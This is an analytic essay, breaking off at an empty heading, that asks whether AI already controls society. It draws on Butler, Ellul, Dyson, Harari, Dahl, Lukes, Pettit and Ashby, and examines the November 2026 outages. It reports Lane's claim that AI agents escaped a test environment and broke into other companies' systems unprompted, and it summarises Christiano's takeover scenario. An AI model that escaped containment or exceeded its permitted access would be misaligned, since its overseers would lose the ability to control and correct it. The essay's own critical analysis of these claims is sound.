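# Has AI already taken control of society? How to assess the claim

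## The claim and the argument behind it

Writers in several fields argue that computer systems already run human society. They disagree about which systems do so, when this began, and whether anyone directs them, but they start from much the same facts. Software picks the posts and news stories people see, sorts job applications, advises judges on parole, trades currencies and, since the early 2020s, holds conversations. The idea is older than the computer, and earlier authors made the claim in similar terms about steam engines and industrial organisation.

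### What its holders say

Alexis Lane (2026) makes the claim bluntly in *AI: The Ultimate Weapon Is Already Here*, a piece for the culture magazine Stanisland with the heading "AI is already in control of the world; we just don't know it yet". Lane gives several grounds. Bots (automated programs) produce 53% of web traffic, a figure Lane takes from the company Imperva. AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and broke into other companies' systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, without being told to. Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude, then reported something similar about its own agents. And 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government for checks that would slow development, which Lane reads as an admission that the companies cannot slow down by themselves. Much of the rest concerns surveillance: AI-powered monitoring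 in China, more than 120,000 Flock cameras in the United States, and live facial recognition by British police. In these cases governments and police forces use AI to watch people, which is a different complaint from AI being in control, and Lane moves from one to the other without noting the change.

Dionysios Demetis of Hull University argues from everyday cases in *Algorithms have already taken over human decision making*, an essay for The Conversation. It followed a journal paper with Allen Lee in which the two concluded that people and information technology have swapped roles. Technology was once a tool people used, but now "it is using and even controlling us". Demetis opens with a biology book whose Amazon price reached $23,698,655.93 because pricing programs kept reacting to each other. Somebody noticed and corrected that price, but he worries more about what nobody notices. Companies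 filter CVs with software, so recruiters never see some candidates. Judges rely on predictions of crime whose workings they cannot follow. By his figure, algorithms alone carry out 85% of foreign-exchange trading. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 9% within minutes and regained most of it by the end of the day, and Demetis stresses that no program malfunctioned. The fall came from millions of automated decisions acting on one another, too fast for a person to intervene, since clicking a button takes a person 215 milliseconds.

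The historian Yuval Noah Harari bases his argument on software's new ability to produce language. In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, an essay first published in The Economist in April 2023, he argues that laws, money and religions exist because people tell and believe stories about them, so a machine that tells stories better than the average person has power over what institutions are made of. He imagines people who get their news and shopping advice from a single AI "oracle", and programs that fake intimacy to change opinions. He went further at Davos in January 2026, comparing AI to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, and predicting that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI", including the legal system (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). Most of these claims are forecasts.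 His claims about the present are narrower, such as that bots have operated as "functional persons" on social media for at least a decade.

In *Childhood's End*, George Dyson (2019) describes how people gradually lost control of machines. Programmers once controlled them by writing their instructions. Then machines began to supply instructions to other machines, and it became hard to find anyone in control. His clearest example is the live traffic map. It starts as a description of the roads, but once enough drivers follow it, their driving changes the traffic that the map describes. The traffic is then controlled with no central model except the traffic itself. Dyson thinks that search engines have also gone from cataloguing human thought to controlling it. "No one is at the controls," he writes. Yet a little further on he writes that new gatekeepers rule a growing part of the world by controlling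 the flow of information, which seems to contradict his claim that no one is in control.

### Before computers

An early version is Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper in June 1863. Butler applied the theory of evolution to machinery. He argued that machines descend from simpler machines, as the watch descends from thirteenth-century clocks, and that usefulness to people determines which machines survive, as natural selection does among animals. People keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expected this power to do for machines what intellect has done for humans. He predicted that humans would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He thought the machines would treat people kindly because they would still need people to build and repair them.

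Butler advised destroying every machine at once. He added that if anyone objects that this is impossible, the objection proves that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". That test depends only on whether people could still get rid of the machines, whatever the machines' goals. Butler says in a preface to his novel *Erewhon* (1872) that he wrote the letter before any other part of the book, and the novel's machine chapters describe a people who followed the advice and destroyed their advanced machines. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of such ideas in the nineteenth century, at least three authors within about twenty years wrote at length about machines that evolve and reproduce.

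The French thinker Jacques Ellul shifted the idea from machines to methods. His book *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English ten years later, is about "technique". The P2P Foundation's page *Technological Society* reproduces his definition of the term, which covers all the methods, in every field of activity, that people arrive at by reason and that are the most efficient of their time. This includes bookkeeping and propaganda as well as looms. Ellul argues that each development creates a need for others. Machines in large numbers need a plan of production, and selling more goods takes banks, credit and transport. Factories draw crowds into cities, which then need planning and mass amusement. The state becomes an efficient administration to coordinate all of this, and because people do not readily fit themselves to such an order, propaganda and psychology are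 used to win them over. The outcome, in his account, is that "technique has taken over the whole of civilization". Ellul insists that the technicians never intended this. He also thinks it useless to hope for reform, because nobody can change one part of the system without changing the whole.

Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) treats such ideas as a theme in the history of political thought. Winner reports the view of radical critics that technology rules all modern thought and activity, and he notes with some impatience that one observer after another "discovers" technology and announces it as news. He also notes that the word's meaning had broadened. A 1909 Webster's dictionary defined technology as knowledge of the industrial arts, while the 1961 edition defined it as the totality of means by which a people provides itself with material goods. Everyday speech by then included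 organisations and methods as well. A broader meaning makes it easier to claim that technology rules us and harder to check that claim. The words "AI" and "algorithm" now raise the same problem, so it helps to define the systems in question.

### The systems and where people meet them

An algorithmic system is software that ranks, scores, recommends, decides or acts. Some of these programs follow rules that programmers wrote. Others use machine learning, in which the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit many examples. Nobody writes the rules for these programs, and often nobody can work them out afterwards. Leah Hawkins's examples in *Artificial intelligence has probably already made decisions about you* (2021) range from assessing insurance claims to recommending songs. In *The Future of Human Agency*, a 2023 collection of expert essays from Pew Research Center, Lia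 DiBello mentions driving routes and shopping suggestions, and Barrett Caldwell mentions cars that keep to their lane.

Feeds, AI assistants and AI agents come up repeatedly in the argument. A feed is the stream of posts or videos that a platform's ranking software selects for a user, typically by predicting which items that user will click on, watch or share. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a conversational program built on a large language model, which is software trained on enormous amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever it receives. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser or a code editor to carry out a task over many steps. It changes files, accounts or orders as it works, and the person who set the task may look only at the result.

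People more or less choose to scroll a feed or question an assistant, but a job applicant whose CV fails an automated filter did not choose to be screened that way and may never learn that the filter exists.

### Six premises

Control is more than making a difference. It is, roughly, the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, even when conditions change or others resist. If algorithmic systems control society in that sense, six things have to be true:

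1. Effect: the systems change what people believe, choose and receive.
2. Steering: these changes follow objectives, and the systems achieve the objectives despite resistance.
3. Own aims: the objectives are not just those of the people who run the systems.
4. No override: people do not in practice overrule the outputs.
5. No way back: people can no longer stop the systems or do without them.
6. Scope: all this holds across the institutions that settle how a society goes, such as governments, courts, markets and the press.

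An AI system's effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. A parole score that only repeated what the judge had already decided would have no effect, no matter how many courts bought it.

To steer something, a system must have an objective as well as an effect, meaning that it keeps pushing towards some result when the first route is blocked. A thermostat steers a room's temperature because it heats harder when someone opens a window. A landslide can change a valley enormously without steering it. The fly book's price had a cause and an effect, but no program was aiming at $23 million, and by Demetis's own account the Flash Crash was equally aimless. Having an objective in this sense doesn't require an inner life. Harari calls AI an agent but also says there is no evidence that it feels anything.

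The premise about a system's own aims separates rule by the system from rule by its owners, and it is the hardest premise to state clearly. James Morris, a computer scientist who also wrote for the Pew collection, says that Facebook instructed its software to raise users' engagement, and that the software learned by itself that surprising or frightening material keeps people there. If so, the company set the goal but did not choose the means. Some readers will see this as the company's aim, carried out crudely, while others will say that the software was by then pursuing something nobody at the company had chosen. The break-ins that Lane cites are a different kind of possible example because, according to Lane, nobody had asked for them at all.

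"No override" means that people don't override the system in practice, even if the rules allow them to. Caldwell expects that people will get settings to limit automation but will mostly leave them at the default. A recruiter may have full authority to reverse a rejection but never do so, because they never see the rejected CV.

Whether people can stop using a system is a separate question from whether they can override its decisions. An agency that accepts every score its software produces might still be able to cancel the contract next year, and a city might be unable to run its roads without a traffic system that it corrects daily. Butler's test and Ellul's remark about the system in which no part can change alone both concern the first question. Some who say that the takeover has already happened do not claim that it is irreversible. Demetis ends by urging people to decide what it means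 "while we still can", and Harari writes that it is still possible to regulate the new tools.

The scope premise extends the claim from particular industries to society. Control of the currency market alone, for example, would not be control of society. The premise also requires the other five to be true of the same systems. If feeds have large effects and nobody can interrupt trading programs, it doesn't follow that any one system has both properties. Since the full claim needs every premise, it can be no more probable than the least probable of them.

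### Weaker claims

Many people who say that algorithms rule us would, if pressed, defend something that needs fewer premises.

| Premise | AI controls society | People rule us through algorithms | Nobody is in control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect | yes | yes | yes |
| Steering | yes | yes | no |
| Own aims | yes | no | no |
| No override | yes | yes | yes |
| No way back | yes | yes | yes |
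| Scope | yes | yes | yes |

"People rule us through algorithms" drops the premise that AI has aims of its own. A clear example is an essay that Savage Minds published in the summer of 2026. It grants that AI systems sometimes escape control but argues that the quieter danger is worse: AI "works exactly as it was designed to" and directs the consciousness of billions of people to serve capitalism. Claude Fortin, a Montreal researcher in the Pew collection, reaches a similar view without the Marxism. She writes that each layer of software between a person and the world filters what gets through, but that someone in power, or an expert working for them, decides at the source what may circulate. In this version, "people" in "no override" and "no way back" has to mean everyone except the rulers, who can presumably alter their own software.

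In the "nobody is in control" version of the claim, no one steers society, so there are no aims to ascribe to anyone. Ellul's argument fits this version, as does most of Dyson's essay. Demetis writes of machines that control us, but his market examples fit this version better than the full claim. The law professor David Barnhizer, also in the Pew collection, describes political, military and business leaders as running an experiment over which they have virtually no control. He reports that various futurists expect control to shift to the AI systems themselves, possibly by 2035 but more likely fifteen or twenty years later. He says he does not know whether the bleakest, "Terminator"-like version of that shift will happen.

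These weaker claims need less evidence, but the people who hold them usually also deny the premise they leave out, so the claims conflict. Fortin says that humans in power control what the algorithms do. Dyson says that we only imagine an army of programmers in control somewhere. They cannot both be right about the same system at the same time, and if either is right about it, the full claim is wrong about it.

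## Influence, power and control

Fortin and Dyson disagree about the facts, and they also seem to disagree about what counts as control. The moon, a traffic light and a slave owner all affect what people do, but few people would describe all three in the same way. Much of the evidence about AI concerns influence, which is weaker than power or control, while the boldest claims are about control.

Something influences people if it affects what they believe, choose or receive, even if nothing intends the effect. The moon influences fishing crews in a shallow harbour because it raises the tides, and they can sail only near high water. Influence is decisive when an outcome would have been different without it. If low water strands one boat and a rival gets a better price by landing the morning's first catch, the moon's influence on which crew got that price was decisive. But the moon has no objective,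 so if the town dredges a deeper channel and the boats can sail at any time, the moon won't adjust to delay them in some other way.

An addictive drug is harder to classify, because people can try to resist it and fail. A smoker may give up every January and be smoking again by February. If overcoming people's efforts were enough for control, nicotine would control smokers. Yet nicotine works in only one way, and where no tobacco is sold it has no other route to the smoker. A tobacco company can try other routes, such as new flavours or lower prices, because it has an objective and the drug is one of its means. Like the company, a feed's ranking software can change its approach. If it predicts clicks, it will offer other material once a user tires of cooking videos. But like the drug, it is a means to someone else's objective, because somebody at the platform chose clicks as the target.

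### Four accounts of power

Political scientists have argued about power since the 1950s. They had people in mind, so their definitions need some adapting to fit software. The usual starting point is Robert Dahl's definition in *The Concept of Power* (1957), quoted in Who Rules America's *Studying Power*. Under this definition, one person (A) has power over another (B) insofar as A can make B do things that B wouldn't have done anyway. Dahl also proposed measuring power as the probability that B does the thing if A acts, minus the probability if A does not. If a favourable risk score raises a prisoner's chance of parole from 50% to 70%, the score's power over that decision is 0.2.

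A traffic light has power in this sense, because drivers wait for it at an empty junction when they would otherwise have driven on. If the light runs on a timer, it does not register whether they stopped. Drivers obey it because of traffic law and the risk of hitting someone who has a green light, so it makes more sense to say that the road authority has power over drivers and uses the light to exercise it. By Dahl's definition, a great deal of software has power, including any navigation app that sends a driver down a different street. Max Weber's older definition, which Who Rules America also quotes, is stricter. Weber meant people's chance of realising their own will "even against the resistance of others", and neither a traffic light nor a parole score has a will.

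Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), criticized how Dahl and others studied power more than they criticized Dahl's definition of it. Dahl had studied New Haven, Connecticut, by tracing who got their way in the city's decisions on redevelopment, schools and party nominations. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that this method misses issues that never reach a decision. They imagine a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing. A researcher reading the minutes would find no dispute. They argued that people also have power when they create or strengthen barriers that keep such disputes from coming into the open.

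The secretary who keeps a minister's diary has power of this kind. The minister makes all the decisions, but a delegation that never gets an appointment can't persuade the minister of anything. The minister can overrule a refusal, but only after hearing about it some other way, such as through a colleague's complaint. This is agenda control, for which voting theorists have exact results. The CV filter that Demetis describes works in much the same way, since the recruiter chooses freely, but only among the candidates the filter leaves. A feed that buries news about a council's budget because few people click on it also narrows what people discuss. Whether this is power in Bachrach and Baratz's sense depends on whose position the omission protects, which is more likely to be the council treasurer's than the software's.

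In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes argued that A can have power over B by shaping what B wants, so that no conflict arises, open or suppressed. Teachers and friends also shape what people want, so Lukes counted such influence as power only when it goes against B's interests. By this definition, AI would have power over someone if a feed gradually gave them a taste for outrage that they would be better off without. It might also have power over users who come to prefer an assistant's company to that of their friends. Applying the definition requires someone to decide what B's real interests are when B disagrees, and researchers dispute whether power can be tested for at all when nobody complains about it.

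Good luck is also easy to mistake for power. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund discuss the suggestion that people who get what they want without trying are lucky rather than powerful. Similarly, if users drift towards short videos while a ranking program is promoting them, the program may have caused the shift, or it may have happened to favour what users were coming to like anyway.

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit defines domination as the capacity to interfere in someone's choices at will, without having to answer to them. One person can therefore dominate another without ever interfering. Pettit's standard case is a slave whose kind master never gives an order. The slave lives much as a free person would, but only for as long as the master stays kind. An observer could not detect the master's power by recording his orders, because he gives none.

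By this standard, a platform owner who could reorder a billion users' feeds overnight dominates those users, even if the owner never does it. An AI agent that handles a firm's payments and has never misdirected one would be in a similar position if nobody at the firm could check its work or withdraw its access. Pettit held, however, that only an agent, meaning a person or an organised group, can dominate, and not an impersonal system. Dyson's traffic, which no one directs, therefore dominates nobody. Whether an AI system could dominate anyone depends on whether it is enough of an agent.

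The kind master also poses some difficulty for the six premises, because he has control without any present effect. Someone could claim that AI systems are in his position, able to rule whenever that would serve their objectives. That claim would drop the effect premise, and measuring what feeds or scores do now could not settle it. It would need evidence about what the systems can do, what they have access to, and who could stop them. Lane and Demetis make a different claim, about things already happening.

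### Control as setting and reaching goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in terms of what people want to achieve rather than who influences whom. People have control if they can set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone desires, or a set of such states, any of which would do. By this definition, nobody has control over travelling faster than light, because it is impossible, or over winning an honest lottery, because nobody can do so reliably. Humanity does not control the sunrise either, because the sun would rise whether or not anyone set that as a goal.

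The definition separates an entity, which sets goals, from the system it uses to reach them. An entity can be a person, a company or a loose community such as the world's mathematicians. Chin and colleagues would treat an AI as an entity if its behaviour is goal-directed enough, even if it is not conscious. A thermostat steers the temperature, but the entity is the person who turns the dial, because that person chose 20 degrees over 15.

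Market prices are a borderline case of control. When frost destroys part of the coffee crop, the price rises, people drink less, growers plant more, and the price gradually falls back. If a government caps the price, some sellers hold back their stock or sell it illegally. The market thus seems to steer towards a result despite resistance. Chin and colleagues also allow for goals that nobody has stated, since they say that mathematics as a field has the goal of discovering truths. But a competitive price settles where the wishes of buyers and sellers balance, and it moves when those wishes change. Nothing in the market can hold coffee at a chosen price unless a trader corners the supply, which gives that trader some control for a while.

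Chin and colleagues list four requirements for being in control, and a delivery company makes a convenient example.

- **Setting and re-setting goals.** If snow closes a road, the company has to send the parcels another way or delay them. If it keeps sending trucks towards the closed road, it will fail at the larger goal of delivering on time at a reasonable cost.
- **A working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.** A driver with the sun in his eyes can't sense the road. A drunk driver may see an obstacle and still not decide to avoid it, and a driver whose brakes have failed decides correctly and cannot act.
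- **Enough variety of response.** The system must have a suitable answer to whatever the environment does. What counts is the range of responses it will actually use. A powerful heater that someone has configured never to run at full power may fail in a blizzard just as a small one would.
- **Aligned subsystems.** The goals of the parts have to fit the goals of the whole wherever the two meet. It doesn't matter to the company that a driver is learning the guitar, but it does matter that the driver and the company agree on where the parcels go.

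The last two requirements often conflict. Drivers who are free to improvise can cope with more surprises, but they also have more opportunities to do something the company doesn't want.

A feed meets some of these requirements and not others. The ranking software senses clicks, decides on an order and intervenes by showing the next post, so it has a loop. It can respond only by showing existing posts to people who have the app open. It can't replace its main goal, because the company sets that. On this account, the company is the entity, the feed is its system, and the company controls, at most, how long people stay. Controlling what they believe would be a further goal, and a claim that the company does so would need its own evidence. As Chin and colleagues point out, an entity can control one goal and not another, even when the second is part of the first. For example, a shepherd with a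 dog can move a flock across a hill without controlling where each sheep steps.

The cases so far come out as follows.

| Case | Influences people | Steers towards a result | Sets its own goals | Who is in control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moon and tides | yes | no | no | nobody |
| Addictive drug | yes | no | no | perhaps the seller, of sales |
| Traffic light on a timer | yes | no | no | the road authority, of traffic |
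| Thermostat | yes, through the room | yes | no | whoever sets the dial |
| Competitive market price | yes | partly | no | nobody |
| Secretary with the diary | yes | yes | yes | the secretary, over refusals that the minister never hears about |
| Kind master | not at present | could | yes | the master |

### Ashby's law

The requirement of variety comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He explains it with a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). One player, D (for disturbance), picks a row of the table below. The other, R (for regulator), sees the choice and picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column cross.

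| | α | β | γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

Suppose R wants the outcome *a*. R answers 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ, and gets *a* every time. R could force *b* or *c* just as easily, so Ashby says R has complete control of the outcome. If R could only play α, the outcome would depend entirely on D.

The general result holds for any such table in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. If D has *r* possible moves and R has *c*, R can't cut the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*. To see why, suppose that R tries to produce the same outcome every time. Because no column repeats an outcome, R has to use a new column for each new row, and after *c* rows the columns run out. The next row must then bring a second outcome. With nine rows and three columns, at least three different outcomes will occur however well R plays.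 If V stands for the logarithm of each number, division becomes subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

This is the law of requisite variety. In Ashby's words, "variety can destroy variety", and under the stated condition nothing else can. He stressed that the law is a fact about tables and does not depend on experiment, so no new machine could break it. The law applies to information as well as action, because a regulator can't respond differently to disturbances it can't tell apart.

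Ashby wrote that, by this law, Hitler's control over Germany amounted to the regulating power of one man and no more, although people commonly called it total. He conceded that the future would have to test this. One reply is that a dictator also has a police force and a party, and their variety counts as his to the extent that they obey him. Software that runs in millions of copies escapes the one-man limit more easily than any dictator, though the copies would also have to pursue the same goal.

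A controller can manage with less variety than the disturbances it faces, because its surroundings may absorb some of the disturbance unaided. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that this makes the law false in general in the stronger form many people remember, which requires the controller to have at least as much variety as the disturbances. Ashby himself gave a version that allows for this absorption. A bacterium can only make more or fewer random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. Similarly, a heater has less to do in a well-insulated house. A small range of responses therefore doesn't prove that an AI system lacks control, if the people or institutions around it already absorb most of what would throw it off course.

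Ashby also distinguished regulation from control. If a perfect regulator must pursue whatever target someone else chooses, that person has complete control of the outcome. Similarly, the better a ranking program gets at raising engagement, the more control goes to whoever chose engagement as the target. Proving that the program is skilled doesn't show whether it has aims of its own.

### A two-point push

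Decisive influence can fall far short of control, as a hypothetical election shows. Suppose the economy, scandals and other factors could leave candidate A anywhere from 10 points behind to 10 points ahead, with every value equally likely. A feed can move this lead by at most 2 points. If A would otherwise lose by 1 point, a 2-point push from the feed decides the race, and A wins by 1.

Before the other causes are known, the push raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. It turns a loss into a win whenever A's lead would otherwise have been between −2 and 0, which covers 2 points of a 20-point range. Dahl's measure of the feed's power over the result is therefore 0.1.

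If the feed's goal is instead to hold A's lead at exactly 3 points, it succeeds only when the other causes would have put the lead between 1 and 5, which happens a fifth of the time, and only if it can predict how hard to push. When the other causes leave A 10 points behind, the best it can do is 8 behind. To hit the target every time, it would need to be able to push by up to 13 points toward A and 7 points away from A. Ashby's law leads to a similar conclusion if everything comes in whole points. The other causes then have 21 possible values and the feed has five moves, from −2 to +2. Since 21 divided by 5 is 4.2, at least five different results remain possible whatever the feed does.

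So the feed can decide a close race without controlling it. But suppose its goal is a majority for A's party in a parliament with 100 seats, each decided by a race like this one. If chance events move each race separately and the feed pushes every race 2 points towards the party, the party's chance of winning at least 51 seats rises from about 46% to about 97%. The feed still can't determine who wins any particular seat, but it comes close to controlling who governs, much as the shepherd controls the flock.

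That result depends heavily on the races being independent. If a national mood moves all 100 together, they behave like a single race, and the party's chance of a majority rises only from 50% to 60%. A rival who can push 2 points the other way cancels the effect completely. Control has to work despite resistance, so judging it from a measured effect on votes also requires knowing how strongly other causes vary and whether anyone would push back.

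### Losing control without anyone gaining it

Most definitions of "AI loss of control" are about losing control of the AI, for example because it escapes human oversight. Chin and colleagues instead ask whether people can still reach their own goals, and they conclude that people can lose control without AI gaining any. They give the example of courts that receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can handle. Ashby's law explains this well, because the fakes add to the disturbances while the court's clerks and procedures stay the same, so more errors get through even though nothing was aiming at wrong verdicts. In the Flash Crash, investors likewise briefly lost the ability to sell at a sensible price without any trading program gaining the ability to set one.

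The definition is too broad. Chin and colleagues' own examples of lost control include a driver who forgot his glasses, a deadlocked parliament and a firefighter whose hose is too short. They acknowledge that no entity is immune to losing control and that such losses "have existed for a long time". But by that definition people had also lost control in 1926, so we can't learn anything about AI from the claim that they have lost it. Chin and colleagues also let whoever sets a goal decide what counts as achieving it reliably. A post office could therefore lose control by starting to promise next-day delivery, even if its letters arrived no later than before.

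The definition is more useful for comparisons. Chin and colleagues insist that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, and it seems reasonable to add a before and an after. A court that used to catch 95 of every 100 forged documents and now catches 80 has lost some control in a sense that anyone can check, and researchers could then ask how much of the drop is due to AI. The comparison also answers the opposite complaint, which Chin and colleagues mention, that people never had control and so cannot lose it, because the earlier rate shows whether the court had any control to lose. But even a large drop would support only the claim that nobody is in control, and only for the goal that researchers measured.

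### Takeover

The opposite extreme is a takeover, in which people lose control and AI systems gain it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described one in a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026 (the date is from Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto*, 2026). The lecture's text appears in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). In a takeover, as Christiano describes it, AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as people do today. He says that he, a member of the audience or Donald Trump would be as ineffective at stopping them as one of those people would be today against the US military.

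This is close to the full claim with its six premises, and it clearly describes something that has not happened yet. The comparison with humans "today" makes sense only if humans are still in charge. Christiano thinks there is a high risk of a takeover within three years. He says that any figure is a subjective opinion, and that the chance would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. According to Infobae, his September estimates for a catastrophic loss of control were lower, at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

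Christiano's description is stricter than Butler's test because it also requires the systems to pursue goals and decide what happens. By Butler's test, a society that can't do without electricity is already in servitude to it.

The military comparison doesn't specify who would have to be unable to stop the AI systems. No private citizen can stop the US military today, but that doesn't mean the military has taken over, because the president and Congress can still give it orders or cut its budget. The test should be whether people acting together through their institutions could stop the systems. BetaKit's report on his second lecture, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), comes closer to this test when it paraphrases a takeover as AI having overpowered governments. But it also describes the AI as making the decisions "in a domain" where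 humans previously had control, and losing control of one domain would be a much smaller event than losing control of the Earth.

### Six test questions

Each premise of the full claim can now have a question that evidence could in principle answer.

1. **Effect:** What would people have believed, chosen or received without the system, and how different is that from what happened?
2. **Steering:** When someone blocks the system's usual route to a result, does it reach the result by another route?
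3. **Own aims:** If the people who run the system wanted a different result, would the system start to pursue that result instead?
4. **No override:** When people would have good reason to reject an output, how often do they actually reject it, counting the outputs that they never see?
5. **No way back:** If people acted together through their governments and other institutions, could they stop the system or do without it, and at what cost?
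6. **Scope:** Do the same systems pass the other five tests in enough governments, courts, markets and news organisations to settle how society goes, whatever everyone else wants?

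## What counts as evidence

Most facts that people cite as evidence that AI controls society would be true even if it didn't. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when rival claims are. A burst water main would leave the pavement wet, but in a rainy city wet pavement is weak evidence of a burst main, because rain wets the pavement too.

The claim that AI controls society has at least four rivals:

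- People rule through the systems. An owner or a government picks the objective, and the software carries it out.
- Software fails in ordinary ways. Programs have bugs, technicians make mistakes, and one failure sets off others.
- Companies compete. Each one adopts AI because it is cheaper or because a competitor has it, and together they bring about a result that none of them chose.
- The systems have strong but undirected influence, like Dyson's traffic map.

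Several of these can be true together. A bank may buy software to keep up with its competitors, and the software may then crash.

### Weighing a sign

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives the claim a 1% chance before looking at any evidence. This is like knowing that AI controls 100 out of 10,000 societies, but not which ones. A certain sign appears in 90% of the controlled societies and 80% of the others, so 90 controlled societies and 7,920 others have it. AI therefore controls 90 of the 8,010 societies with the sign, so seeing the sign raises the probability from 1% to about 1.1%.

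Now take a sign that appears in only 50% of the controlled societies but in 1% of the others. That makes 50 and 99, so someone who sees it should think there is a 50 in 149 chance, or about 34%, that AI is in control. This sign is missing from half of the controlled societies and is still far better evidence. What matters is the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is 1.125 for the first sign and 50 for the second. Bayes' theorem puts this in terms of odds:

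odds after = odds before × (likelihood if the claim is true ÷ likelihood if it is false)

The starting odds are 1 to 99. The first sign makes them 1.125 to 99, and the second makes them 50 to 99.

Weak signs can add up, but slowly. It would take about forty independent signs like the first to bring the odds to even. If all forty appear because computing became cheap, anyone who has seen one should expect the rest, so the other thirty-nine add almost no evidence.

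The absence of a sign can also be informative, even if its presence would be only weak evidence. If the first sign were absent, the probability that AI controls society would fall from 1% to about 0.5%, because the sign is twice as likely to be absent in a society that AI doesn't control.

Ruling out one rival explanation raises the probability of the claim less than people tend to expect. Suppose the claim starts at 1% and the other 99% is split evenly between the four rivals, treated as mutually exclusive for simplicity. If an investigation then rules out ordinary software failure completely, the claim rises only to about 1.3%, because the other three rivals gain in the same proportion.

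### Signs that people often cite

AI is widespread, as the scope premise more or less requires, and the claim would be much weaker if AI were rare. But a technology can be widespread without controlling society, as electric motors are. Companies would have spread AI widely just to save money, and governments would have done so to watch people, even if AI had not taken control.

Lane's figure that bots produce 53% of web traffic has a similar weakness. A bot may be a search engine's crawler, a shop's price checker or a criminal's password guesser, and competition between companies is enough to explain the first two. The figure also counts visits to websites, which are weak evidence of what people read or decide. Bots from unrelated companies all pushing towards the same result would be much better evidence, but no one can tell from a total whether that is happening.

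Surveys of how much control people feel they have need more careful interpretation. Pew Research Center has asked Americans how much control they feel they have over the use of AI in their lives. People might answer "little or none" because AI rules them, or because their employer or phone company added AI to something without asking, in which case people at those companies made the decision. The question is also about each person's own control, so the answers are only weak evidence of whether people acting together could stop the systems.

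Surveys are also hard to interpret because different versions of the claim predict different answers. If AI systems ruled by overruling people, people would probably notice and say they lacked control, but they might feel quite free if the systems shaped what they want. Anyone citing a survey should say beforehand which version it is meant to test.

An official's statement is strong evidence when the official has seen something that others haven't and would probably have said something else if the claim were false. In November 2026, a US cabinet member suggested that AI was behind a run of outages, and his remark is a good test of that standard.

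### The outages of November 2026

The first large failure was a Microsoft 365 outage that lasted from 16:20 UTC on Thursday 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a consultant's summary of Microsoft's final report. For much of that time, many customers could not reach Outlook or Teams. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that hospitals and universities in Canada lost email, and that Australia's spy agency and federal police were among the organisations affected.

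At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on the Friday, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) communications network became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports. The government stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m., the longest such halt since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, gives the FAA's count of about 12,462 cancelled flights, not all of which the agency blamed on the halt.

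Workday, whose software many employers use for payroll, then went down from Friday evening into Saturday, and some workers couldn't clock in, according to Protos' *LIVE* (2026). On Monday 16 November, a fault at JPMorgan Chase delayed transactions across several banks, and United Airlines held departing flights for about an hour and 40 minutes. On Tuesday, Apple, Marriott and the classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) had failures, according to Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026).

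On the Monday evening, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin discussed the outages with Sean Hannity on Fox News. He said the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had told him the incidents were "all individually unrelated" and showed no sign of an attack. He then passed on another explanation, detailed in IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026). About three hours earlier, a contact in the technology industry had told Mullin he believed it was "the SI", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. On this theory, programs that write code had been repairing themselves, and each repair set off further changes until older systems could not keep up.

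Mullin would not name the contact, except to say that it wasn't Elon Musk. He didn't identify any program that had done this or any system it had affected, and he said only that the theory "kind of makes sense to me". His often-repeated "98% certainty" was that there had been no cyberattack, and he didn't explain how he had arrived at that figure. Yet Hindustan Times headlined its report *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026). People had stated the theory more firmly each time they passed it on, though nobody had added any evidence.

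Mullin was fairly likely to hear such a theory even if AI had nothing to do with the outages, because AI was constantly in the news and he was asking people in the technology industry for explanations. The remark is therefore weak evidence, like the 90%-against-80% sign. A named program and a log of its changes would have been stronger evidence, because investigators could have checked them.

Townhall's *Markwayne Mullin Addresses Fears of a Cyberattack* (2026) found the theory "especially convincing" because of its timing. It dates the massive expansion of SMART, the FAA's AI planning tool, to 10 November, three days before the ground stop. But according to Outlook India, the expansion was only announced that day. SMART combines about 200 streams of data to help specialists advise human operators, and officials and its developer said it played no part. An agency modernising its equipment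 will nearly always have announced or installed something new shortly before a failure.

### What the investigations found

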